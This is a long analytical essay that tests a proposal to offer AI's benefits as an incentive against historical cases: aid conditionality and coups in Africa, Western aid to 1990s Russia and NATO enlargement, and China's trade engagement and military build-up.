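*Did aid promote democracy* (2015) offers another possible reason for the change. It argues that donors began to monitor African aid more closely, which left incumbents with less money to distribute to their supporters and forced them to concede political rights. Its test separates technical assistance, which donors supervise closely, from other aid. On this account, aid can help democracy without any threat to withdraw it, provided that rulers can't spend it on patronage. Both mechanisms could have operated at once, but neither accounts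 for the whole change, because protesters in several African capitals were demanding elections as their governments ran out of money. The effect in Dunning's data is also small, which limits how much credit donors could claim.

#### Elections after coups

Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans studied governments run by soldiers who had just seized power, which ought to be hard to influence. *Putsch for Democracy* (Goemans and Marinov 2008) begins with two coups. The Greek colonels who took over in 1967 kept power for seven years, while the officers who overthrew Mali's dictator in 1991 held competitive elections a year later. More generally, the great majority of successful coups before 1991 left their leaders durably in power, but most of those between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years. According to the published version, *Coups and Democracy*, the countries most dependent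 on Western aid were the first to change.

Their explanation is a model with two decisions. A plotter first chooses whether to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability α. If it succeeds, he can try to stay in power, which works with probability β and is worth 1 to him if it does, or call elections, which are worth tₘ to him because voters will then decide policy. He tries to stay if β is at least tₘ. A successful coup is therefore worth V to him, the larger of β and tₘ, and he attempts one only if α × V is at least tₛ, the value to him of leaving things alone.

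Suppose that tₘ is 0.4, tₛ is 0.3 and β is 0.8. A plotter with an even chance of success expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a coup. This is more than tₛ, so he attempts it and, if he wins, stays in power. Now suppose that the threat of losing aid cuts β to 0.3. This is less than tₘ, so holding elections becomes the better choice after a coup, and a successful coup is worth 0.4. The same plotter now expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is less than tₛ, so he leaves the government alone. A plotter with an 80 per cent chance of success expects 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so he still attempts the coup and, if he wins, holds elections.

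The same pressure can therefore produce both fewer coups and more elections after coups, and both happened. Leaders who had come to power by coup ran 42 countries in 1976 and 21 in 2004. Donors had also made the threat to suspend aid explicit. An American law requires the government to suspend aid after a coup, and the EU made a comparable commitment in 1991.

An article from Oxford University Press (2016) accepts that this pressure helps explain why elections now follow coups, but argues that such work has overstated the link with democracy, partly because elections are a poor guide to it. Kenya's 1992 election illustrates the problem, since a test that counts elections will record a success even where a ruler has merely learned to win them.

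#### The coups since 2020

The pattern Marinov and Goemans found has weakened since 2020. Mali was their example of soldiers handing back power, but its army overthrew the government in 2020 and again in 2021, postponed the elections it had promised, and dissolved all political parties in 2025. Soldiers also took power in Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, among other countries. In Gabon and Guinea, the coup leaders held presidential elections in 2025, within five years of seizing power, and each won by a very large margin.

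In the model's terms, β had risen again, partly because coup leaders had other patrons. Mali's junta brought in Russian mercenaries in late 2021, and the last French troops left the following year. Niger expelled French forces after its coup of July 2023 and received Russian instructors in 2024. China had by then become a major lender and trading partner across Africa, and it did not ask for elections. None of this fully replaced Western aid, but a junta's most urgent need is often protection, which Russia offered. Gold exports gave Mali and Burkina Faso another source of income.

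Western governments also hesitated to carry out their threats. The United States had a drone base in Niger, and took more than two months to declare the overthrow of the country's elected president a coup, a finding that restricted aid by law. It lost the base anyway in 2024. In 2025 it closed its main aid agency, USAID, and cut much of its foreign aid for reasons unrelated to how recipients governed. Aid gives a government no reason to reform if it expects to lose the aid, or to keep it, whatever it does.

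### Why the same pressure had different results

Levitsky and Way's study of competitive authoritarian regimes allows a fairer comparison between the two regions than the general record does, because it excludes countries such as Poland that were democracies early on. It follows all 35 regimes that held real but unfair elections at some point between 1990 and 1995, and records what had become of them by 2008. The table sorts the study's results by region.

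| Region | Regimes | Democratised | Government fell without democratisation | Same rulers or chosen successors stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| The Americas | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Former Soviet Union | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Asia | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 14 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Levitsky and Way attribute the differences to two kinds of relationship with the West. *Leverage* is how vulnerable a government is to outside pressure, which is greatest where it depends on Western money or protection. *Linkage* is how dense a country's ties to the West are, through trade, travel, education, migration, media and organisations. Most African governments were highly vulnerable but had few such ties, while Slovakia had both the vulnerability and the ties.

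When a ruler cheats in a country with high linkage to the West, foreign journalists and human rights groups report the abuse, and Western governments come under pressure to respond. Businesses, officials and voters who would lose from isolation turn against the ruler. In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way find that incumbents in such countries gave up power because the international consequences of cracking down were too severe. Where linkage was low, rulers stayed in power if their parties and security forces were well organised. Otherwise they fell, and their successors usually governed in the same way.

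Levitsky and Way conclude in *International Linkage and Democratization* that conditionality and diplomatic pressure were rarely sufficient alone. Five of the six cases in the Americas democratised without any offer of EU membership, which makes it harder to attribute democratisation to the size of the EU's reward alone. The effect of ties to the West is also hard to isolate, because countries with strong ties tend to be wealthier and closer to rich democracies, and 35 cases are too few to separate these influences with confidence. Benin, Ghana and Mali democratised despite weak ties.

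The gains also proved less secure than they looked in 2008. Mali is now a military dictatorship, and Nicaragua, one of the successes in the Americas, has become a harsh autocracy under Daniel Ortega. Linkage seems to have been more reliable in helping countries become democratic than in keeping them democratic.

Levitsky and Way (2020) add that in the 1990s outright dictatorship became too hard to sustain for all but a handful of states, usually those with nuclear weapons, oil or very large domestic markets. China has nuclear weapons and a very large domestic market, and Russia has nuclear weapons and oil. The rewards therefore had the least influence on the countries a coalition of democracies would most want to isolate.

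### What this implies for an offer of AI's benefits

The size of the reward is the most promising part of Amodei's proposal. Treatments for major diseases could be worth more to a poor country than any aid programme of the 1990s, and a dictator might want some of them for himself. But Mečiar turned down an offer of enormous value to Slovakia because accepting it threatened his hold on power. A comparable offer from the coalition would probably have the most effect in countries where voters can remove a government that refuses it, which they cannot do in a closed dictatorship.

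The coalition must also be able to withhold the reward, which is much easier with some benefits of AI than with others. Once a government knows how to make a drug, or holds a copy of a model, the coalition can't take it back. EU membership is similarly hard to take back, but the EU can at least freeze a member's funds. The coalition can more easily cut off access to models running in its own data centres, so this access gives it more lasting leverage. A prudent government would keep an alternative supplier for that reason. With medicine, democratic governments would also face strong pressure from their own citizens not to deny a cure to the subjects of a bad ruler, and a dictator who counts on that pressure has little reason to comply.

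Conditionality also worked best in the 1990s, when no rival power offered a substitute. The coalition, however, would have to compete with free Chinese models, which only need to be good enough that a government would rather use them than hold an election it might lose.

Dunning's result suggests a more basic problem with the entente strategy. The strategy aims to isolate rivals, so each country that might defect to China is valuable to the coalition for that reason alone, as Moi's Kenya once was to the West, and a threat to cut it off becomes less credible. A coalition that insisted on democratic reform would have to let some countries go to its rival, which Western donors seldom did during the Cold War.

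The coalition could instead use the same resources to build linkage, by admitting more foreign students and researchers, opening its markets, and letting foreign hospitals and companies work directly with its own. Many people in a country, not only its rulers, would then have a stake in good relations. Levitsky and Way's evidence favours this over a bargain between governments, though it would take years. It would also spread knowledge of AI, which a coalition trying to protect a narrow technical lead might not accept.

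## Russia, the defeated rival that was offered a place in the order

The third condition of the entente strategy is that rivals give up competing in return for benefits, and Russia in the 1990s is the closest case. It inherited the Soviet Union's seat on the UN Security Council, its foreign debts and, by 1996, all its nuclear weapons. Western governments offered it loans, a place at their summits and a partnership with NATO. For about ten years Russia largely cooperated. Its last troops left Germany and the Baltic states in August 1994, and its military spending collapsed. But in 2014 it annexed part of Ukraine, and in 2022 it began the largest war in Europe since 1945.

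### What Western governments offered and what they paid

In October 1991 Yeltsin announced rapid market reforms and asked the West for help. One of the first things the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, did was send officials to Moscow to secure repayment of Soviet debts, according to GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2000). Russia had very little to pay with. Its net foreign reserves were $2.25 billion at the end of March 1992, according to the official history of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that struggle to pay their foreign bills.

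In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, announced a $24 billion G7 package for Russia. It included $11 billion in credits, mainly to buy food, and $6 billion for a fund to support the rouble. GAO found that some of the package had already been promised and some never arrived. Jeffrey Sachs, a Harvard economist advising the Russian government, estimated in *Home Alone 2* (1992) that about $10 billion in lending had arrived by the end of the year, most of it short-term credit for grain and other basic goods, with almost no link to reform.

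The G7 left most of the lending to the IMF, which pays out loans in instalments and expects borrowers to meet targets on measures such as the budget deficit. GAO figures show how much the IMF approved and how much it paid out.

| Approved | Amount ($bn) | Paid by August 2000 ($bn) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | First year of market reform |
| June 1993 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yeltsin and parliament in open conflict |
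| March 1994 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Three months after communists and nationalists won an election |
| April 1995 | 6.8 | 6.8 | First war in Chechnya |
| March 1996 | 10.1 | 6.2 | Under three months before the presidential election |
| July 1998 | 11.2 | 4.8 | Four weeks before Russia defaulted |
| July 1999 | 4.5 | 0.6 | A month after the Kosovo war |

The IMF often lent for political reasons. In March 1994 its board was worried about how Russia had carried out the first programme, but paid anyway to show support for the government. In 1996 it kept paying although Russia repeatedly missed its tax targets. Auditors later found that Russia had given the IMF false information between 1995 and 1998. In the summer of 1998 the IMF was reluctant to lend more, but President Clinton urged it to do so after a personal appeal from Yeltsin, the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported.

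An American government estimate put international aid to Russia up to September 1998 at $66 billion, excluding food loans and trade credits. Poland received about $36 billion in five years, and Germany spent more than $500 billion on its formerly communist east. That comes to about $450 for each Russian, $950 for each Pole and over $30,000 for each east German. Meanwhile, Russians were moving their own money abroad, an average of $11 billion a year from 1994 to 1998 by the Russian central bank's estimate. The total for those years was about two and a half times what the IMF lent Russia in the whole decade.

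Western governments also offered Russia status. Russia attended parts of the G7 summits from 1994, and in 1998 the group became the G8, although the finance ministers kept meeting as seven. In May 1997 Russia and NATO signed the *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* in Paris, to soften the effect of NATO's plan to admit Central European members. The *Founding Act* declares that the two sides "do not consider each other as adversaries". It set up a joint council for consultation, and NATO said it had no intention of placing nuclear weapons in the new member states. The act was not legally binding, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *NATO and Russia Agree Accord* (1997) noted, and it gave Russia a voice in NATO's affairs but no veto.

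NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic on 12 March 1999, and twelve days later began bombing Serbia to stop its ethnic cleansing of Kosovo. NATO did not ask the Security Council for authority, because Russia would have used its veto. Russia walked out of its joint council with NATO, but later helped to negotiate the settlement. Owen Harries, editor of *The National Interest*, had complained after the Clinton–Yeltsin summit of March 1997 that Russia was close to becoming an honorary member of NATO with something like a veto, but the bombing showed that Russia had no such power over the alliance.

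### The failure of Russian democracy

By then Russian democracy was already in trouble. In September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved a parliament that opposed his reforms, although the constitution did not allow it. The parliament's armed supporters attacked a television station and the mayor's office in Moscow, and on 4 October tanks shelled the parliament building. Almost 150 people died, by the official count. Western governments supported Yeltsin. In December, voters approved a new constitution that gave the president much more power, and Yeltsin's successor inherited that power.

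The economy was also collapsing. GAO reports that output in 1995 was about 65 per cent of its 1991 level, and that by 1999 the average Russian's income had fallen nearly 40 per cent from its 1990 level. In early 2000, 41 per cent of Russians lived below the official poverty line. The official figures probably exaggerate the fall in output, because many businesses had stopped reporting their activity, and industrial electricity use fell much less than recorded production. Even so, many Russians came to associate democracy with poverty and disorder.

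Late in 1995 the government handed control of some of Russia's most valuable companies to a few financial groups, which lent it about $1 billion. Western governments and lenders did not strongly object. Yeltsin's approval rating was below 10 per cent, and the communists seemed likely to win the 1996 presidential election. The new owners put aside their quarrels to back him, the main television channels campaigned for him, and in July he beat the communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov. Levitsky and Way class the Russia of these years as competitive authoritarian, and the outside world had helped Yeltsin keep his advantage as the incumbent.

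The economy grew by 0.8 per cent in 1997, according to the IMF (1999), but on 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its debts. Output fell by 4.6 per cent that year and prices rose by 84 per cent. Yeltsin dismissed one prime minister after another before appointing Vladimir Putin, a former intelligence officer, in August 1999. Yeltsin resigned on 31 December and made Putin acting president.

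### The return to competition

Putin began to concentrate power almost at once. Laws passed in 2000 reduced the autonomy of the regions. The government also moved against opposition media, and in 2001 a state-controlled gas company took over NTV, the main independent television channel. In 2003 police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man and a funder of opposition parties. From 2005 the president appointed regional governors, whom voters had previously elected.

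Relations with the United States were still good in those years. Transcripts that the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, obtained through a lawsuit show President George W. Bush telling Putin that he would want him in his foxhole. At their first meeting, in June 2001, Putin raised the possibility of Russia joining NATO (Yemets and Mazurenko, 2025). But the Kyiv Post's *Declassified Papers Detail Putin’s Take on Ukraine in Bush Talks* reports that he was bitter about the collapse of the Soviet Union in the same conversation. His bitterness suggests that he was less content with the new order than his public speeches implied.

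Russia's economy grew by about 7 per cent a year between 1999 and 2008, helped by high oil prices. It paid off the IMF early, in 2005, and most of its remaining Soviet-era debt to foreign governments in 2006, so Western lenders lost their leverage. In February 2007 Putin told a security conference in Munich that a world with a single master was unacceptable, and accused NATO of provoking Russia by expanding.

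In April 2008, at a summit in Bucharest, NATO declared that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members, but gave neither a date. A few days later Putin told Bush that Ukrainian membership would cause "long-term confrontation", according to IANS's *Putin warned Bush about NATO, Ukraine years before rupture*. In August, after Georgia attacked the breakaway region of South Ossetia, Russian forces invaded Georgia. Russia then recognised South Ossetia and another region, Abkhazia, as independent states.

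Relations improved after Barack Obama took office in 2009, but worsened again after protests in Russia in late 2011 and Putin's return to the presidency in 2012, following four years as prime minister. In February 2014 protesters in Kyiv brought down Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych. Russia seized and annexed Crimea and supported an armed rebellion in eastern Ukraine, in which about 14,000 people died over eight years. The other members of the G8 suspended Russia. In February 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine.

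Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine when the war entered its fifth year in February 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired that month. Russia had put its economy on a war footing, and China was buying much of the oil that Europe no longer wanted. Putin's presidential term runs until 2030.

### NATO enlargement as the cause

George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, warned in a February 1997 article that enlarging NATO would be the "most fateful error" of American policy since the Cold War. He expected enlargement to inflame Russian nationalism, harm Russian democracy, bring back the atmosphere of the Cold War and perhaps stop the Russian parliament from ratifying START II, a treaty to cut nuclear weapons (article reprinted in the US Senate record by Moynihan, *NATO Enlargement*,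 1998). Most American experts on Russia agreed that enlargement would do lasting damage to relations with Russia, according to Brookings' *The U.S. Decision to Enlarge NATO*.

Russian nationalism and hostility did grow, but ten years passed between Kennan's article and the Munich speech, and relations in 2001 and 2002 were better than when he wrote. The Russian parliament ratified START II in 2000, a year after NATO admitted its first new members. The treaty never took effect, mainly because the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Enlargement also cannot explain the shelling of parliament in 1993, which came before NATO had decided to admit any new members. However, Kennan also wrote that Russians would resent enlargement but have no choice except to accept it. Putin's mild reaction in 2002, when NATO invited Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to join, may therefore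 have reflected Russia's weakness more than his views.

The Clinton administration also wanted the prospect of membership to encourage reform in Central Europe, according to a Wilson Center account. Critics of enlargement tended to discount this purpose. Central European governments had their own reason to join, since Soviet troops had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

John Mearsheimer, a realist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case against enlargement in a 2014 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He blamed the West for the crisis in Ukraine, arguing that no great power would let a hostile alliance move into a country so important to its security. He counted the EU's expansion and Western support for Ukrainian democrats as part of the same threat. This makes his argument harder to refute, because almost any Western contact with Ukraine would count as a provocation.

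The historian Mary Elise Sarotte, in *Not One Inch* (2021), objects less to NATO's enlargement than to how it was done. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, had suggested to Gorbachev that NATO might not move "one inch" eastward if a united Germany stayed in the alliance. No treaty contained this promise. Kennan thought the Americans had not meant to deceive anyone, but Harries argued that Moscow had let go of its empire on the understanding that the West would not exploit the retreat. In 1994 NATO began the Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to all the former communist states, including Russia and Ukraine. Sarotte argues that the programme could have let countries move closer to NATO at different speeds without dividing Europe again, and that Washington gave up this flexibility when it pressed ahead with full membership.

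Her book stops in 1999, but NATO's 2008 promise at Bucharest that Georgia and Ukraine would become members fits her argument well, because it alarmed Russia without protecting either country. It is harder to say whether a slower enlargement would have kept Russia cooperative. If Russia had turned hostile anyway, the delay would have left Poland and the Baltic states exposed.

### Too little aid

Sachs blamed the West's stinginess for undermining the reformers. Prime Minister Yegor Gaidar had told Russians to expect the $24 billion and lost credibility when most of it did not arrive. He left office in December 1992. Sachs proposed a new package of about $27 billion, with $8 billion in grants for unemployment benefits, medical care and pensions, and $10 billion from the IMF, most of it to stabilise the rouble. The package would have cost the United States about $3 billion a year, or 1 per cent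 of its defence budget. Poland had already received similar help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Dismal Decade*, it got a fund to support its currency, a pause in debt payments and the cancellation of half its debt.

This is plausible because the money would have come early, before the fight with parliament and before a few businessmen owned the best companies. But Sachs also described how the central bank had roughly tripled the money supply in five months by lending to failing factories. He thought Western aid would have spared the reformers such compromises, though the industrial lobby would have had the same reasons to want the aid money. GAO concluded that aid had little effect where Russians lacked the consensus and political will for reform.

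More aid might have helped Russian democracy survive, but poverty cannot directly explain why Russia began to compete again. Russia was most cooperative when it was poor and became hostile after it grew richer and paid off its debts.

### Fear of democracy next door

Michael McFaul was American ambassador to Russia from 2012 to 2014. In *What Putin Fears Most*, Person and McFaul (2022) argue that Putin regards Ukrainians and Russians as one nation and fears that a successful democracy in Ukraine could lead Russians to want the same. They point out that Russian complaints about NATO rose and fell, rising after democratic breakthroughs in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004, the Arab countries in 2011 and Ukraine again in 2014. In 2002, by contrast, Putin called Ukraine's relations with NATO a matter for those two partners. In December 2011 Russia itself had its largest protests in twenty years,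 over a fraudulent election.

The events can be set beside each other to see which explanation fits.

| Years | NATO | Upheaval in the neighbourhood | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–04 | Invites and admits seven countries, three of them Baltic | Protesters topple governments in Georgia and Ukraine | Largely accepts the Baltic entries; turns against the new Georgian and Ukrainian governments |
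| 2008 | Promises Georgia and Ukraine eventual membership | None | Invades Georgia |
| 2013–14 | No active Ukrainian bid | Protesters topple Ukraine's president | Annexes Crimea |
| 2018 | No Armenian bid | Protesters topple Armenia's prime minister, but the country stays in Russia's alliance | Accepts the change |
| 2022 | No change in Ukraine's position | None | Invades Ukraine |
| 2023–24 | Admits Finland and Sweden | None | Protests, but attacks neither |

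Person and McFaul's account explains 2014 better than NATO enlargement does. Yanukovych had dropped Ukraine's bid for NATO membership in 2010, and the protests began when he refused to sign an agreement with the EU. Their account of Georgia is weaker. Russia invaded almost five years after the revolution there but only four months after the Bucharest summit, which they do not mention. They also cite the friendly NATO–Russia summit of November 2010, where nobody complained about enlargement. But Ukraine had just abandoned its bid, so the NATO explanation would also predict a lack of complaints.

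Armenia counts against the idea that democracy alone provokes Russia. Finland counts against the idea that NATO's approach to the Russian border is enough, although most of the Russian army was busy in Ukraine when Finland joined in 2023. Georgia and Ukraine were turning towards the West and lacked NATO's protection. In *What Putin Fights For*, Doris and Graham reply to Person and McFaul that Putin saw democracy and NATO as parts of one Western effort to contain Russia, so his dislike of democracy and his dislike of NATO reinforced each other. This fits the record better than either explanation alone. It also means that NATO probably made Russia more hostile while keeping its own members safe.

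McFaul still held his view in 2025, when he told a Ukrainian broadcaster that Putin knows NATO will never attack him, according to Espreso's *Putin fears Ukrainian democracy more than NATO expansion* (2025). If he is right, the threat to Putin was Ukrainian democracy itself, and the entente strategy cannot remove that threat through tact about alliances. A coalition that wants democracy to spread cannot promise a dictator that his neighbours will stay undemocratic.

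Also, only a ruler with something to lose from fair elections would have that fear. Yeltsin had already built a presidency with few checks, and Putin had brought television under his control before the Georgian revolution. The domestic causes therefore came first, and they made Russia's later quarrels with its neighbours much more dangerous.

### The part played by nuclear weapons

In 1999, after the rouble fell, Russia's economy was smaller than Belgium's at market exchange rates. A country that weak would normally have had to accept its creditors' terms, but Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads.

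In the 1990s the arsenal helped Russia get money. GAO found that when the Soviet Union fell, Western leaders worried most about who would control the arsenal. In June 1998 the IMF's Michael Mussa said Russia was "too important to fail", the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported. That view made the threat to withhold aid hard to believe. The EU suspended most new aid in December 1999 over Russia's conduct in Chechnya, and resumed it in July 2000 while the war continued.

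Russia's nuclear weapons also ruled out using force against it. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, but it could not have bombed Russia over Chechnya at an acceptable risk. The Realist Review's *Missed Chance* quotes a transcript of Putin and Bush's last meeting, in April 2008, in which Putin reminded Bush that a missile from a submarine in northern Europe could reach Moscow in six minutes, and said Russia's whole nuclear response would be in the sky within minutes. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden sent arms but refused to send troops or close the airspace, because he wanted to avoid a third world war. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Deterrence has also restrained Russia, which has not openly attacked the NATO countries that arm Ukraine.

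Germany and Japan gave up military competition for good after the victors of 1945 occupied both countries, disbanded their armies and rewrote or supervised their constitutions. Nobody could do that to Russia, which kept its army, its arms industry and many of its Soviet-era officials. Russia accepted a junior place in the order while it was weak, and could reject it once it recovered. A coalition ahead in AI would face the same problem with any nuclear-armed rival, unless its lead somehow made the rival's weapons useless.

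The benefits of AI could keep a rival to the bargain longer than loans did, because a government that has paid off its debts may still want new medicines each year. But Russia also had a great deal to lose in 2022. It sent most of its gas exports to Europe, imported Western technology and kept about $300 billion of its reserves where Western governments could freeze them. Putin invaded Ukraine knowing that he was putting much of this at risk, though he may have underestimated how those governments would respond.

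## China, which grew rich inside the order and armed against it

China got the main thing it wanted, access to the markets of the rich democracies, whereas Russia received far less from the West in the 1990s than its reformers had hoped for. China's economy grew from about a sixteenth the size of America's in 1991 to a little under two-thirds today. The Communist Party still governs alone, and it has used part of the new wealth to build armed forces that could keep American ships and aircraft away from the Chinese coast. The entente strategy's third condition requires that benefits can persuade a rival to stop competing, and China was the case where they had the best chance of doing so.

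### The case for trade

In 1993 President Clinton made China's normal trade status, the low tariffs that the United States gives almost every country, depend on progress over human rights. China conceded little, American companies feared losing the market, and in May 1994 Clinton dropped the condition. China's leaders had judged correctly that they would keep the low tariffs without complying. The policy that followed, which its supporters called *engagement*, offered trade and diplomatic contact without political conditions.

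By 2000 China was close to joining the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for international trade and settles disputes over them. Congress could not stop that, but it could decide whether to make China's normal trade status permanent rather than renew it every year. Clinton argued for permanent status in his *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (2000). He called the WTO agreement "the equivalent of a one-way street", because China would cut its tariffs by half or more over five years while the United States only kept its market as open as it already was.

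Clinton also expected political effects. The Chinese state had been most people's employer and landlord, and state workplaces had run their schools, clinics and shops. He expected foreign competition to shrink the state companies, so that the party would lose these means of control. People who could pursue their own ambitions would, he thought, "demand a greater say". He expected the internet to help too. The number of Chinese internet addresses had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he compared censoring the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

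Clinton's example was Shenyang, a city of failing state factories. After a large protest there, the authorities let residents vote in some local elections, though the party still chose the candidates. He also quoted Martin Lee, the leader of Hong Kong's Democratic Party, who feared that hopes for political and legal reform would recede if Congress refused.

Amodei's hopes for democracy inside authoritarian countries likewise rest on prosperity and on information that governments cannot block.

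### What happened to Chinese politics

China joined the WTO in December 2001. Its economy grew from about $1.3 trillion that year to $18.7 trillion in 2024, according to the World Bank. Clinton was right that the state would employ and house far fewer people. But the party found other means of control. It began admitting private business owners as members, and since they relied on officials for licences, land and loans, few of them campaigned for elections. It blocked foreign websites and made Chinese internet companies police their own users. Over a billion Chinese people now use the internet under one of the world's most thorough systems of censorship.

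Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012 and made the system harsher. Police rounded up human rights lawyers in 2015, and from 2017 the government detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang on a huge scale. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency. In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. A court there gave Lee a suspended prison sentence the next year, and his party voted to dissolve in December 2025.

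Boix estimates that doubling a country's income adds about 0.2 to its democracy score. China's income per head has risen more than tenfold since 1991 after inflation, which is over three doublings. By that estimate, China should have become considerably more democratic, even allowing for a weaker effect at higher incomes. V-Dem has instead classed it as a closed autocracy throughout. One exception does not refute an average, but China is the country that matters most to the strategy.

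### Whether engagement was meant to change China

American officials later disowned the policy. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative said that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO", according to Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018). A decade earlier, the journalist James Mann had asked what would happen if China grew rich and remained a one-party state, according to Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018).

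Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, gave the fullest reply in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* (2019). He argues that democracy was never the main aim of engagement. Officials expected trade to make Chinese society more liberal, in the sense that people would want more choice and a more responsive government, but they did not assume the party would give way. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, said in 1997 that progress on human rights was "by no means inevitable". Robert Kapp, who lobbied for the trade bill on behalf of American business, told the Senate that it would not create a multi-party democracy in Beijing.

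Johnston also checks China's record in the six areas where Clinton, in 1997, expected engagement to draw it into international arrangements: security, trade, arms control, terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston finds that China came to support existing rules more in all of them except human rights. He cites surveys in which young, educated city dwellers and people with foreign contacts hold more liberal views than other Chinese people.

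Johnston is right about most of the officials but generous to Clinton. In a passage he quotes, Clinton predicted that the spirit of liberty would grow in China just as the Berlin Wall had fallen, and added "I just think it's inevitable". In the March 2000 speech, Clinton said that economic innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand", but also that WTO entry did not guarantee reform. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate* (2000), he had admitted that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. He used the hope of a freer China to win votes without promising that it would come true.

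Johnston's defence also allows an excuse for the policy's political failure. If Washington never pressed hard for human rights, we can learn little from the record about what firm pressure would have achieved. Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton scholar, thinks the obstacle was the party. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* quotes his view that Washington underestimated the party's "resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness". The failure of the 1993 conditions supports his view, though the United States abandoned them within a year.

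The two sides also disagree about what would have happened without engagement. An opinion piece in The Japan Times (2019) argued that the policy made China "richer but not freer" and so empowered an aggressive autocracy. Johnston answers that China might instead have been poorer, more hostile and more heavily armed. China has spent about 1.7 per cent of its output on its armed forces over the past decade, so with an economy half as large it would have had to spend 3.4 per cent, slightly more than the American share, to pay for the same forces. A hostile China could have afforded that, but trade allowed it to arm without giving up prosperity.

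A coalition that shares the benefits of AI could make the same mistake. Growth and better technology would enlarge a rival's military budget even if it spent the same share of its income on arms. Under Amodei's bargain, unlike under engagement, the rival would have to stop competing before it received the benefits, but the coalition would have to verify that it had stopped and keep checking afterward.

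### Three shocks to the Chinese armed forces

China's leaders had reasons to arm from the start of the period. M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, argues in *Active Defense* (2019) that China rewrites its military strategy when the way wars are fought has changed and the party's leaders are united enough to agree on a response. The Gulf War showed that warfare had changed. Iraq had a large army with many Soviet and Chinese weapons, much like China's own, and it lost in six weeks. But the party was divided after the Tiananmen killings, and China did not adopt a new strategy until January 1993, after its leaders had settled their quarrels. The new strategy was to prepare the armed forces for local wars under "high-technology" conditions.

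Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, puts more weight on fear of the United States. In *The Long Game* (2021), which draws on party documents and memoirs, he argues that Tiananmen, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse led China to see the United States as its main threat rather than a partner against Moscow. China responded with what he calls *blunting*, or weakening American power without openly challenging it. It invested in mines, submarines and missiles, which could inflict unacceptable losses on American forces in a war near China, and put off building aircraft carriers, which were vulnerable and would have alarmed its neighbours.

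The next shock concerned Taiwan, the self-governing democratic island that Beijing claims. In June 1995 the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university, Cornell. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that summer and again in March 1996, just before the island's first direct presidential election, which Lee won with 54 per cent of the vote. Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China had no reliable way to find or hit them. China then ordered two Russian destroyers armed with supersonic missiles that the Soviet navy had designed to sink American ships, and bought more Russian submarines.

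In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. Many Chinese leaders did not believe it. They ordered faster work on advanced weapons under a programme called 995, after the year and month of the bombing. The war also affected Chinese doctrine, and in 2004 the armed forces revised their 1993 strategy to stress the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons.

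Fravel's explanation would apply even to a country with no particular enemy, since the Gulf War had shown that an army like China's was obsolete. China's choice of weapons fits Doshi's explanation better. Submarines and anti-ship missiles are of little use on China's land borders, but a country needs them to keep the American navy out of a war over Taiwan.

### How precision strike spread

In 1991 the United States had a near-monopoly on large-scale *precision strike*, the ability to find a distant target and hit it with a guided weapon. A few allies had some laser-guided bombs but relied on the Americans for much of the intelligence. To carry out such strikes alone, a state needs sensors to find the target, communication links to relay its position before it moves, and a weapon that can correct its own course.

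China built the whole system over about twenty years. It developed its own navigation satellites and used other satellites and long-range radar to search for ships. In 2010 American commanders judged that China had begun to field the DF-21D, the first ballistic missile designed to hit a moving ship. Longer-range versions followed, the latest being the DF-27. Its range is 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, according to Erickson (2025), *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and part of the American mainland. The Pentagon now counts an anti-ship version as operational.

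Nobody has tested these weapons against a carrier that is jamming, manoeuvring and shooting back. But precision weapons have clearly spread, even to much weaker forces. In 2022 Ukraine sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet with missiles of its own design. From late 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement in Yemen, fired anti-ship ballistic missiles at vessels in the Red Sea. They damaged several merchant ships, though American destroyers shot down many of the missiles.

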